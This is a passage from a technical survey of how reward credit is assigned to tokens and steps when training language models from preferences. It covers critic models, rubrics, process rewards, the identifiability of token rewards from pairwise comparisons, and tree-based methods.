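Wu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary preference training, using the same group of annotators. On 200 test questions, annotators found its answers more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. They also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. For overall quality, they preferred its answers on 61 questions (30.5%) and those from ordinary preference training on 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

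The preference-trained policy was also trained with a poor reward model, which predicted only 57.2% of human choices correctly. The model for missing information, also trained on pairs, predicted 70.9%. Part of the advantage may therefore come from asking narrower questions, which are easier to answer consistently, rather than from giving rewards more often.

An experiment on toxic text isolated the effect of reward timing. A single classifier scored the text after every sentence, and the reward for each sentence was the resulting decrease in toxicity. These rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text, so the goal is the same as with one reward at the end. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward. Here the timing made a clear difference, although the texts had at most 48 tokens.

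### A language model as the critic

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, replaced the annotators with a language model. This critic gets a description of the task and of what to look for, usually three worked examples, and the policy's prompt and output. It can also get the final reward, which helps to align its comments with the goal. The critic then lists the passages that helped or hurt. In a task where the policy should write positive text, every token in a positive passage gets +1, every token in a negative passage gets −1, and the rest get zero. The total reward is a weighted sum:

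$$r_t = \alpha_1\, r_t^{\text{final}} + \alpha_2\, r_t^{\text{critic}}$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.2$, a negative passage of five tokens reduces the reward by 1 in total. The critic does not change during training. The table shows results with GPT-2 Large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic.

| Task | Measure | PPO, final reward only | PPO with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
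| Avoiding toxic text | Chance of a toxic text among 25 samples | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Score from a preference reward model | 3.25 | 3.88 |

The gain does not require a critic stronger than the policy. When Llama 2 served as both, the chance of a toxic text fell from 12.5% to 3.7%, and the method still beat PPO with the same amount of computation. Giving random rewards to the same share of tokens brought no improvement, so the gain depends on which tokens the critic marks.

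The summarisation task is the closest to preference-based alignment, because its final reward came from a model trained on 92,000 human comparisons. The critic was not trained on those comparisons. Its rewards came from GPT-3.5's assessment of each passage, guided by three examples, and do not necessarily match what the annotators valued. The two seem to have been compatible here, since human raters also found the summaries better in coverage, coherence and factuality.

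### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

By 2026, many trainers were giving the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the reward, where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the judge's score for criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

A rubric lists separate criteria for quality, but the judge usually applies them to the whole response. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the reward in this setup as still sparse, because the judge reads the complete response before marking each criterion true or false. *ARCO* (2026) also notes that earlier rubric methods for agents scored whole attempts. It trains a model to write and apply a rubric for each step instead.

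*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to reward the individual actions of an agent that searches the web and writes a report. Whenever the agent opens a page, a judge compares the page with the evidence already found for each criterion. New evidence earns 0.5 if it is valuable and 0.2 if it is partial, repeated evidence earns nothing, and the page's credit is the sum over all criteria. A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by a search result that the agent did not open. The trainer normalises these credits over all research turns in eight attempts at the same question and adds them to the GRPO weight for the final report.

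An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 61.7 on four research benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for one trained by GRPO with only the report's reward. When the judge ignored the evidence already found, the average over three of the benchmarks fell by 3.0 points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from rewarding new evidence rather than any relevant page. Training took 14.9% less time than GRPO despite the extra judging, partly because the agent learned to finish its research in fewer turns.

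*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work into planning, research, review and writing. A judge writes criteria for each stage by comparing several attempts at the same question, then scores every stage. Each stage also gets credit for the scores of later stages, so a plan that leads to a good report is rewarded for it. In runs of equal length from the same starting model, this did better on average than scoring only the report. *CoCA* (2026) still judges the whole response, but divides each criterion's credit among the tokens according to how much the criterion shifts the model's token probabilities. It reports an average gain of 4.2% over standard rubric training in medicine and science.

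All of this depends on how accurate the judge is. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports how well a language model labeled the steps of a question-answering agent. People agreed with 84% of its labels on 50 attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with a frontier model was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but they make up nearly all of a mathematical solution.

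### Correct steps that make no progress

Even a perfect judge of correctness may reward the wrong behaviour. In the earlier multiplication example, a correct line lowered the chance of success and a wrong one raised it. If every correct step earns a point, a policy can also gain points by restating the question. Fu and colleagues argue more generally that training on correctness may not produce the policy with the best final results.

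Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. A policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution, and this measure does not penalise them unless they reduce that chance. They estimate the chance with a separate model called the prover, $\mu$, and weight each step $a$ in the policy gradient by

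$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a), \qquad A^{\mu}(s, a) = Q^{\mu}(s, a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

where $Q(s, a)$ is the chance of success after the step and $V(s)$ is the chance before it.

If the prover were the policy itself, the second term would only make the ordinary update larger, because subtracting the baseline $V^{\pi}(s)$ turns the weight into $(1+\alpha)A^{\pi}(s,a)$. VinePPO's gains come only from estimating these advantages more accurately. If the prover is so weak that it fails after every step, or so strong that it succeeds after every step, its success rate is the same after good steps and bad ones.

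One way to build a prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt, which raises a success rate of $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 5% to 10%. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance rises from 18.5% to 34.4%, so the step's reward is 0.16 instead of 0.05. If a step raises the policy's chance from 50% to 70%, the prover's gain is only 0.05 with $K = 4$ and practically zero with $K = 32$.

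The prover matters only because each step gets credit for just its own progress. If a step also got credit for all later progress, the prover's values would serve only as a baseline, as in potential-based shaping. The method is therefore somewhat biased.

Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's progress and used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. These models were more than 7 points more accurate than models trained with a reward model that scored only final answers, and they needed about a sixth as much training to match that baseline. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models being trained soon surpassed it.

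This reply depends on checkable answers, because the prover's values are learned from sampled solutions that have them. Reports and conversations don't, so the trainer must again ask a judge. Zhang classes such judgements as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against actual continuations or interventions. Zhu and colleagues' credit for new evidence is a partial substitute, because it measures progress towards the criteria but not towards a good report.

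### What a label adds to a preference pair

Unlike a preference pair, a step or passage label locates an error and, in Wu and colleagues' scheme, gives its type. It also doesn't depend on a comparison with another response. If the first mistake in a ten-step solution is in step 7, the label shows that the first six steps were sound, which a lost comparison would not show.

Labels on steps and passages add the most information when a response is flawed. Lightman and colleagues point out that step labels are equivalent to a verdict on the whole solution when every step is correct. When there is a mistake, the labels also show where it is. Some faults, such as missing information, have no location in the text, so Wu and colleagues had to train their reward model for missing information on comparisons between whole responses.

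Labels also don't show which response people would prefer if one has a false sentence and the other has two irrelevant ones, whereas an annotator's choice between the two does. Wu and colleagues therefore had to set the weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 themselves, and changing only the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made the average response 46% longer.

The reported cost of human labels is moderate. Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per question, either for error labels on one response or for comparisons among four responses, which give six pairs. Each task took about 6 minutes, compared with 15 minutes to write a good answer. For mathematics, Lightman and colleagues argue that labeling steps only up to the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, because an annotator without an answer key has to look for a mistake anyway.

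## What a comparison of two responses determines about their parts

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its token rewards. An annotator who prefers one finished response to another then gives the trainer information about the two totals, but not about how each total is divided among the tokens. For example, if the winning response has three tokens and the losing response has a total of 1, the preference indicates only that the three token rewards add up to more than 1. Rewards of 2, 0 and 0 would satisfy this, and so would 0, 0 and 2.

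| Token rewards of the winner | Winner's total | Difference from the loser | Predicted chance of winning | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |

The loss is $-\log \sigma(2 - 1)$ in every row, so training on this pair does not favor any row over the others. Rewards of −50, 0 and 52 would give the same loss.

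The trainer can also add to both scores any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, since the comparison depends only on the difference between the scores. This is fairly harmless in training, because GRPO and similar methods subtract the prompt's average score.

A single label doesn't even determine the difference between the two responses' scores, because the loss keeps falling as that difference grows. The best-fitting difference is finite only if repeated judgements of the pair disagree or similar pairs have the opposite label. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

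### Why more pairs don't settle it

Suppose a language has only two tokens and every response is exactly three tokens long. There are then 8 possible responses and 14 token rewards: 2 for the first position, 4 for the second and 8 for the third. Even if annotators compare all 28 pairs of responses as often as the trainer likes, they determine only the 7 independent differences among the 8 totals, which leaves 7 degrees of freedom in the token rewards. One is a constant for the prompt, which shifts all 8 totals equally, and the other six correspond to the prefixes of one or two tokens. For any of these prefixes, raising the reward of its last token by 5 and lowering the reward of every possible next token by 5 leaves every total unchanged.

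This is potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, in tasks with discounting, even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping. The result assumes that annotators make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Perfectly consistent annotators would reveal less, because the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two responses are in reward, and without it the comparisons give only their order.

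If two responses differ only in their last token, comparing them can determine the difference between the rewards for those two tokens, because the rewards for the shared tokens cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. Comparisons can't isolate earlier tokens this way, because the difference in totals also includes the rewards for the tokens that follow.

A trainer can still find the best policy, because shaping leaves it unchanged. If each token's weight is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, the three rows of the table give the winner's tokens weights of (2, 2, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), which differ only by a baseline. The choice of row matters much more if the trainer weights each token by its own reward alone, because training on the three rows then moves the policy in different directions.

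### A score for an unfinished response can be anything

A standard reward model scores a response after its last token, but a trainer can also run it on an unfinished response. Some methods for guiding text generation rely on this. They leave the language model unchanged and choose each next token by its log-probability plus a constant times the reward model's score for the resulting prefix.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show why this is risky. Their Theorem 1 concerns a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses only, and establishes that it may give an unfinished response any score at all. The proof writes the score of a prefix of $i$ tokens as the sum of its token rewards:

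$$r(s_{i+1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{i} r(s_t, y_t)$$

Training on full responses constrains the left side only when $i$ is the full length. This leaves more unknowns than constraints, so the scores of shorter prefixes can take any value.

In the paper's example, the reward model gives every unfinished response a score of 0 and assigns the whole reward to the last token. This model can fit the comparisons perfectly, but a language model guided by it would choose every token except the last as it would without guidance. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes a related problem for policies trained directly on pairs: a Bradley-Terry model of whole sequences does not model preferences between partial ones.

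The theorem establishes only what the loss allows. Training might still produce useful prefix scores, because a real network uses the same parameters for finished and unfinished text. Some of Rashid and colleagues' own results suggest this. When they guided summaries of Reddit posts with an ordinary reward model, a different reward model scored the summaries 1.57 on average, compared with −0.11 for unguided sampling. The guided method also always chose the top-scoring token instead of sampling, which may explain part of the gain.

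A small test with people was less encouraging. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, left a quarter of them whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the shortened ones. These figures are very uncertain because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

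### Standard reward models on half a response

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) ran a much larger test, training seven standard reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. A tenth of its roughly 80,000 preference pairs were held out for testing. At the final token, the models gave the better response the higher score 83.9% to 93.5% of the time. After the first half of each response, they did so only 48.0% to 60.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two largest models reached 60.1%, and none of the others exceeded 52.3%.

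The scores for unfinished responses were also erratic, changing more from one token to the next than most single tokens could plausibly matter. In the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the root-mean-square change per token was about 3 points. A 3-point gap between two finished responses would mean a 95% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

These results are good evidence against using a standard reward model's prefix scores as intermediate rewards, but we can infer little from them about how much information the first halves contain. The loss has no term for unfinished text, so a network could represent everything relevant about a prefix internally and still give it an unrelated score.

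Changing the loss while keeping the same pairs can separate these explanations. When Nikulkov also trained each prefix score to predict the final score, accuracy on first halves rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%, while accuracy at the final token barely changed. The pairs therefore contained information about early text that the standard loss had not made available in the prefix scores. The comparison does not show which tokens in those first halves made the response better.

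### How much the opening reveals

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the information in early text more directly by removing the rest of each response. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length, kept the original label, and trained a standard reward model based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs for testing reward models.

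| Training dataset | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Half of each response was thus about as useful as the whole, and more useful for RLHFlow. But the effect varied widely by type of question. RLHFlow's gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat and safety questions fell slightly. With the Skywork data, cutting responses in half raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2%. This drop suggests that the second halves contain some useful information, even though removing them barely changes the average.

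Much shorter openings still carried some information. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, which has ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, reward models trained on only the first 10% of each response averaged 70.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for models trained on full responses.

Qi and colleagues also used the shortened pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Training on full responses raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against a standard baseline from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%, but training on only the first quarter left it at 21.1%, slightly below where it started.

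The paper's example suggests why the opening of a response can be enough to predict whether people will prefer it. The question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The preferred response begins by naming 9.9 and the rejected one by naming 9.11, and the rest of each only justifies that answer. But if two solutions work towards their answers and are identical until one has an arithmetic error in its last line, their first halves can't be used to predict which one people will prefer.

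An opening can also predict the label without being the reason for it. For instance, if one language model wrote most of the preferred responses in a dataset, its habitual first sentence would identify them. Rewarding that sentence would teach the policy a habit rather than whatever made the responses better. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened responses may raise benchmark scores while moving further from what people value.

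### Preferences based on regret

The argument so far assumes that people compare sums of rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) instead think that people mostly judge how good the decisions were, given the available options.

In one example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Two agents start from the same square and take two steps each, one towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each agent equally often, though most people would surely prefer the one that moved towards the goal.

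Knox and colleagues measure this difference with regret, which is how much a piece of behaviour loses compared with the best possible course. For a segment of $n$ steps with predictable transitions,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_1) - \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t + V^*(s_{n+1})\Big) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} A^*(s_t, y_t)$$

where $V^*$ and $A^*$ are the value and advantage under the best possible policy. The agent that moved away has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them, and the other agent has a regret of 0. The chance that a person prefers one segment is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that this model fitted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did.

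If people judge by regret, a function fitted to their choices as a reward is actually an approximation of the optimal advantage, $A^*$. This would be useful because an advantage already assigns credit to each decision. In simulations on 100 small grid worlds, an agent learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. The regret model generated the preferences in these simulations, so they show that the learned function is useful if people judge by regret, but they don't test whether people do.

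Suppose a language model is solving 17 × 24, and all reward comes at the end: 2 for a clean, correct solution and 1 for a solution that makes an error and then corrects it. One unfinished response has reached "17 × 20 = 340" and another "17 × 20 = 350". Neither has received any reward yet, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers the first. The first can still receive 2, so its regret is 0, while the second can receive at most 1, so its regret is 1. The regret model therefore predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first.

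If both responses finish as well as they can, their totals are 2 and 1, and their regrets are still 0 and 1. The summed-reward and regret models then both predict a 73% chance that the first response is preferred. The two models always agree on finished responses to the same prompt, because each response's regret is then $V^*(s_1)$ minus its total, and $V^*(s_1)$ cancels in the comparison. Knox and colleagues note this equivalence for segments that start in the same state and run to the end of a task with predictable transitions. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it for text generation.

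The regret model therefore adds no information about tokens when people compare only finished responses. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that regret generally makes it easier to identify the reward behind people's choices, but that benefit disappears when the two models make the same predictions. Knox and colleagues also treat a whole response as one action when they apply their argument to chatbots. The learned function would then be the advantage of a turn in a conversation, not of a word.

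### Assumptions that would determine the token rewards

One option is to ask people to compare fragments of responses. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof allows very flexible comparisons, even between one step and an empty fragment, and it assumes that people judge a fragment by its summed reward. If Knox and colleagues are right, people instead judge a fragment by where it is heading. Even so, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that comparing shorter segments can resolve credit-assignment problems that arise when people compare full trajectories. But unfinished text is hard to judge, and Rashid and colleagues note that most preference datasets contain no comparisons of fragments.

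A trainer can instead define a token's reward as the change it makes in the expected total, given a specified policy for completing the response. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows three ways to divide those totals. The last column assumes a policy that writes each response a quarter of the time.

| Response | Total | All reward at the end | Change in the best possible total | Change in the policy's average total |
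|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| ABD | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| AEF | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | 0.5, −1, 0 |
| GHI | −1 | 0, 0, −1 | −3, 0, 0 | −1.5, 0, 0 |

All three columns predict the same result for each of the six possible comparisons because their sums differ only by a constant, which is 2 for the best possible total and 0.5 for the average. However, token A's reward is 0 in one column and 0.5 in another. Once the trainer has chosen a policy, the token rewards are unique, but calculating them requires the total for every response the policy could produce, and a preference pair covers only two responses.

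Rashid and colleagues avoid that requirement by assuming that if one response beats another, each prefix of the winner also beats the equally long prefix of the loser. A prefix then scores well if responses in the dataset that begin with it tend to win, so its score effectively depends on how the policy that generated the data completes it.

Comparing only prefixes of equal length still leaves some ambiguity, because adding a constant to every score at one length changes no comparison. It does change the reward of every token at that position, and so how much total reward a longer response gets. Knox and colleagues found in grid worlds that a similar arbitrary constant can make an agent seek or avoid the end of its task.

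Prefix scores can't always reproduce the preferences exactly, either. Suppose one prefix always leads to a total of 0, and another leads to 3 or −3 with equal probability. Completions of each prefix beat completions of the other half the time, so the two prefixes must have the same score. But a response with a total of 3 beats the first prefix's completions 95% of the time and the second's only 75% of the time, which is impossible if the scores are equal.

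*TokenRatio* (2026) makes the assumption for single tokens. At each position, it treats the winner's next token as better than the loser's, judging each token given its own prefix. This provides a comparison at every position, but it also penalizes good tokens in a response that lost because of one bad line.

The trainer can also restrict the form of the reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove that a log-ratio reward can represent any preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model of summed token rewards:

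$$r(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

This form removes the ambiguity because the next-token probabilities under $\pi$ must sum to one after the prompt and after every unfinished prefix. In the toy language, this gives seven constraints, as many as the numbers that the comparisons left free. The solution still depends on $\beta$ and the reference model, so two trainers with identical preference data can get different rewards for the same token.

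## Why demonstration and prefix-tree methods do not carry over directly

Demonstration methods and prefix-tree methods both rely on facts about the responses that a preference comparison doesn't establish. These facts are missing even if a trainer treats the preferred response in each pair as a demonstration, or the two responses together as a small prefix tree. The trainer can supply some of these facts with new samples or new labels.

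### Better than one alternative

Demonstration methods assume that the expert's text is close to the best possible, but an annotator's choice shows only that they preferred one response to another. If two responses to "What is 17 × 24?" give 418 and 4,008, an annotator may prefer 418 because it is closer to the correct answer, 408. A demonstration method would then treat 418 as an expert's answer and reward the policy for writing it.

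Both responses in a pair may also come from models weaker than the one being trained. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by removing from the preference dataset UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Training the larger Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using the same pairs for DPO instead raised the average slightly, to 64.5.

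A simpler experiment shows why the two results differ. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on responses with a chosen number of bold section headings, then counted the headings in the trained model's responses.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

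Imitation moved the model towards three headings, fewer than it already wrote. Training on the comparison moved it towards more headings, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison thus gives the policy a direction to move in without a target at which to stop.

Pairs of weak responses can still be useful at scale. Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters, with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model paired against those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on eleven benchmarks, although the original data came from much larger models and used GPT-4o as the judge. The preferred responses only had to be nearly as good as what the policy could already write.

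Imitating only the preferred responses also discards the information in the rejected ones. If two responses are identical except that one ends with a false sentence, imitation raises the probability of the whole preferred response, including the text that both share. DPO depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the shared opening cancels and only the text after the responses diverge affects the update.

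### When the policy already writes better text

Many demonstration methods also use text the policy generates, partly because imitation alone teaches the policy little about recovering from its own mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) cites theoretical bounds under which the loss from plain imitation can grow with the square of the sequence length. It therefore learns a reward from demonstrations and uses it in reinforcement learning, without preference labels.

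These methods assume that the policy's text is worse than the demonstrations. For example, the discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues train rewards whatever distinguishes a demonstration from the policy's responses. If the demonstrations are preferred responses from a model weaker than the policy, the discriminator may reward signs of poorer writing.

Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B, and its benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2 instead. Both changes are small but in the expected direction. SPIN ranks every demonstration above the policy's own response, so it would produce the same reversed pairs if the demonstrations came from the smaller model.

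Yang and colleagues raised a different objection, that earlier methods for learning token rewards "require abundant expert data". In one of their tasks, a model had to find a five-token prompt that would make another language model classify text accurately. They had 16 labelled texts per class and no expert prompts to imitate, but they could rank candidate prompts by how well the classifier performed with each.

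That objection is strong for tasks like this one, where no expert text exists, but weaker for general preference training, where a dataset may contain tens of thousands of preferred responses. Even then, the trainer doesn't know whether those responses are better than what the policy would write.

### A tree with two responses

Tree methods need several responses to each prompt, shared openings, and final scores on a common scale. We can see what happens without them by scoring the winner of a single pair 1 and the loser 0, then applying Tran and colleagues' formula, which defines a prefix's value as the average score of the responses that begin with it. In this example, the winner is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408" and the loser is "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68, so 418".

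| Part of the response | Winner | Loser | Credit in the winner | Credit in the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | 17 × 20 = 340, | 17 × 20 = 340, | 0 | 0 |
| First differing token | 17 | and | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Text before the answer | × 4 = 68, so | 17 × 4 = 68, so | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 408 | 418 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt and the shared opening both have a value of 1/2, which changes to 1 or 0 at the split and stays there. All the negative credit is therefore assigned to the harmless word "and" rather than to the wrong answer. If the responses had started with different words, the first token of each would have received all the credit.

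Tran and colleagues' full method, TEMPO, adds this credit to GRPO's weight, which is +1 for every token of the winner and −1 for every token of the loser. The first differing tokens then get +2 and −2. TEMPO does discourage the wrong answer, but no more than the correct steps before it, and the tree only doubles the weight on "17" and "and". LEAF, the method of Gerogiannis and colleagues, does not single out those two words. If it checks the point where the responses split, its formula gives the shared opening zero and every later token the same +1 or −1 as GRPO.

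More pairs for the same prompt would not necessarily help, because each label only records which of two responses was better. Suppose responses A and B share one opening and have true scores of 3 and 2, while C and D share another and have true scores of 1 and 0. Annotators compare A with B and C with D. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both openings get a value of 1/2, although their true averages are 2.5 and 0.5. B also gets a lower score than C, despite being better. Comparing responses across the two groups would reveal these differences. InstructGPT's annotators made such comparisons when they ranked several responses to one prompt, but responses to the same prompt don't necessarily share an opening.

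When responses do share an opening, it is often a stock phrase and may be of little interest. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that prefix matches can only become rarer with depth, so a method that maximizes the number of matches will choose early ones.

Tree methods also generate far more responses per prompt than the two in a typical preference pair. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and two new continuations of each, all from the current policy, which gives 12 responses for a program to score. Preference data is usually fixed before training and often comes from other models, so even a large tree built from it would estimate how well those models complete a prefix, rather than how well the current policy does.

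Some tree methods compare only two attempts at a time. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) trains agents by comparing two attempts from the same point, each with a reward of 0 or 1, so the difference is −1, 0 or 1. A difference of 0 shows that both attempts succeeded or both failed. An annotator who has to choose between two responses cannot report a tie, even when the responses are equally good. The tree method also combines its comparison with two broader ones and keeps a record of past results, so it doesn't depend on a single pair.

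*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes comparing the branches of a tree as a form of preference learning. Its method also compares attempts across trees, because a single tree may contain too few for a reliable average. A tree with scored endings can produce preferences between branches, but an ordinary preference pair doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the tree.

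### Letting a reward model score a new tree

The trainer can overcome most of these problems by using the pairs only to train a reward model. The current policy then generates a tree of responses, and the reward model scores each finished response in place of a checking program.

Completing each prefix with the current policy and scoring the results with the reward model works in principle, because the reward model scores only complete responses, as it was trained to do. Its scores for one prompt are on a common scale, and using the current policy for the completions determines how to divide a response's total reward among its tokens.

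The first cost is sampling. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for a common design in which the policy writes $M$ full responses and then $N$ continuations of each from random points:

$$\text{finished responses} = M(N+1), \qquad \text{cost} \approx M\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\right)\ \text{full responses}$$

Generating a continuation takes about half as much computation as generating a full response, on average, because it starts partway through. With $M = 4$ and $N = 2$, the trainer gets 12 finished responses for about the computation needed to generate 8 from scratch. The reward model must then score all 12.

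The second problem is error in the reward model. Suppose its errors on single responses are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point. If two competing branches have two endings each, these errors give the estimated difference between the branches a standard error of 1 point, and sampling noise adds to that. With 16 endings each, the standard error from the reward model falls to about 0.35 points.

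Averaging over the endings doesn't remove errors they all share. If the reward model overrates long answers, every padded ending will score too highly, and the tree method will assign the extra credit to the token where the padding begins. Better credit assignment could then help the policy exploit the reward model faster. The two tree methods that produce 12 responses in these examples take their scores from a verifier, so we can't tell from their results how much this matters with a learned reward.

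### Collecting comparisons on a tree

Another option is to change which responses people compare. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a fine-tuned model write a tree of responses to each prompt, in which each path from the prompt to an end of the tree was a full response. They then drew pairs of these responses, and GPT-4, in place of human annotators, labelled about 20,000 pairs for each of three tasks. It received the prompt and the pair's shared opening as context and judged the text that followed.

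Qiu and colleagues also collected the same number of labels on independently written responses. They trained a reward model on each dataset and ran PPO with each reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the tree data.

| Task | Win rate against the policy trained with independent responses |
|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 74% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 63% |
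| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 58% |
| Average | 65% |

Annotators would also have about 21% less text to compare on average, because they could skip the shared openings, but the reduction was almost zero for dialogue summaries. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. This could favour a reward model that had learned GPT-4's preferences, but both policies had this advantage.

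According to Qiu and colleagues' theory, the tree should help most when a task is very diverse and labels are scarce. Under some other conditions the tree and independent responses are equally good, and in one case independent responses are better.

These results concern the quality of the reward model, which scored whole responses, so they don't show that the tree produced accurate credit for single steps. Qiu and colleagues also tried preference data in which half or two-thirds of the responses were unfinished, and found that using only complete responses worked best.

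A trainer could still use the same labels to compare branches. Suppose a response can continue with X or Y, and each continuation has two endings. If X's endings win three of the four possible comparisons with Y's, that is some evidence for choosing X. A tree with three levels of two-way branches has eight endings and 28 possible pairs. Sixteen of these pairs split at the first branching point, eight at the two points on the second level, and only four at the four points on the last level. Pairs drawn at random would therefore give little information about late decisions, so the trainer would have to choose more pairs that split late.

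Ordinary preference datasets don't contain such trees, so this approach needs new labels. Qiu and colleagues suggest that chat services could collect some of them, since users already create a new branch of a conversation when they edit an earlier message.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

A trainer who has both kinds of data need not turn one into the other. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use both to train one reward model. Their method, AIHF, alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward. For a demonstration $y^E$ and a response $y$ from the policy, the reward's parameters move in the direction

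$$\nabla_\phi \big[\,r_\phi(x, y^E) - r_\phi(x, y)\,\big]$$

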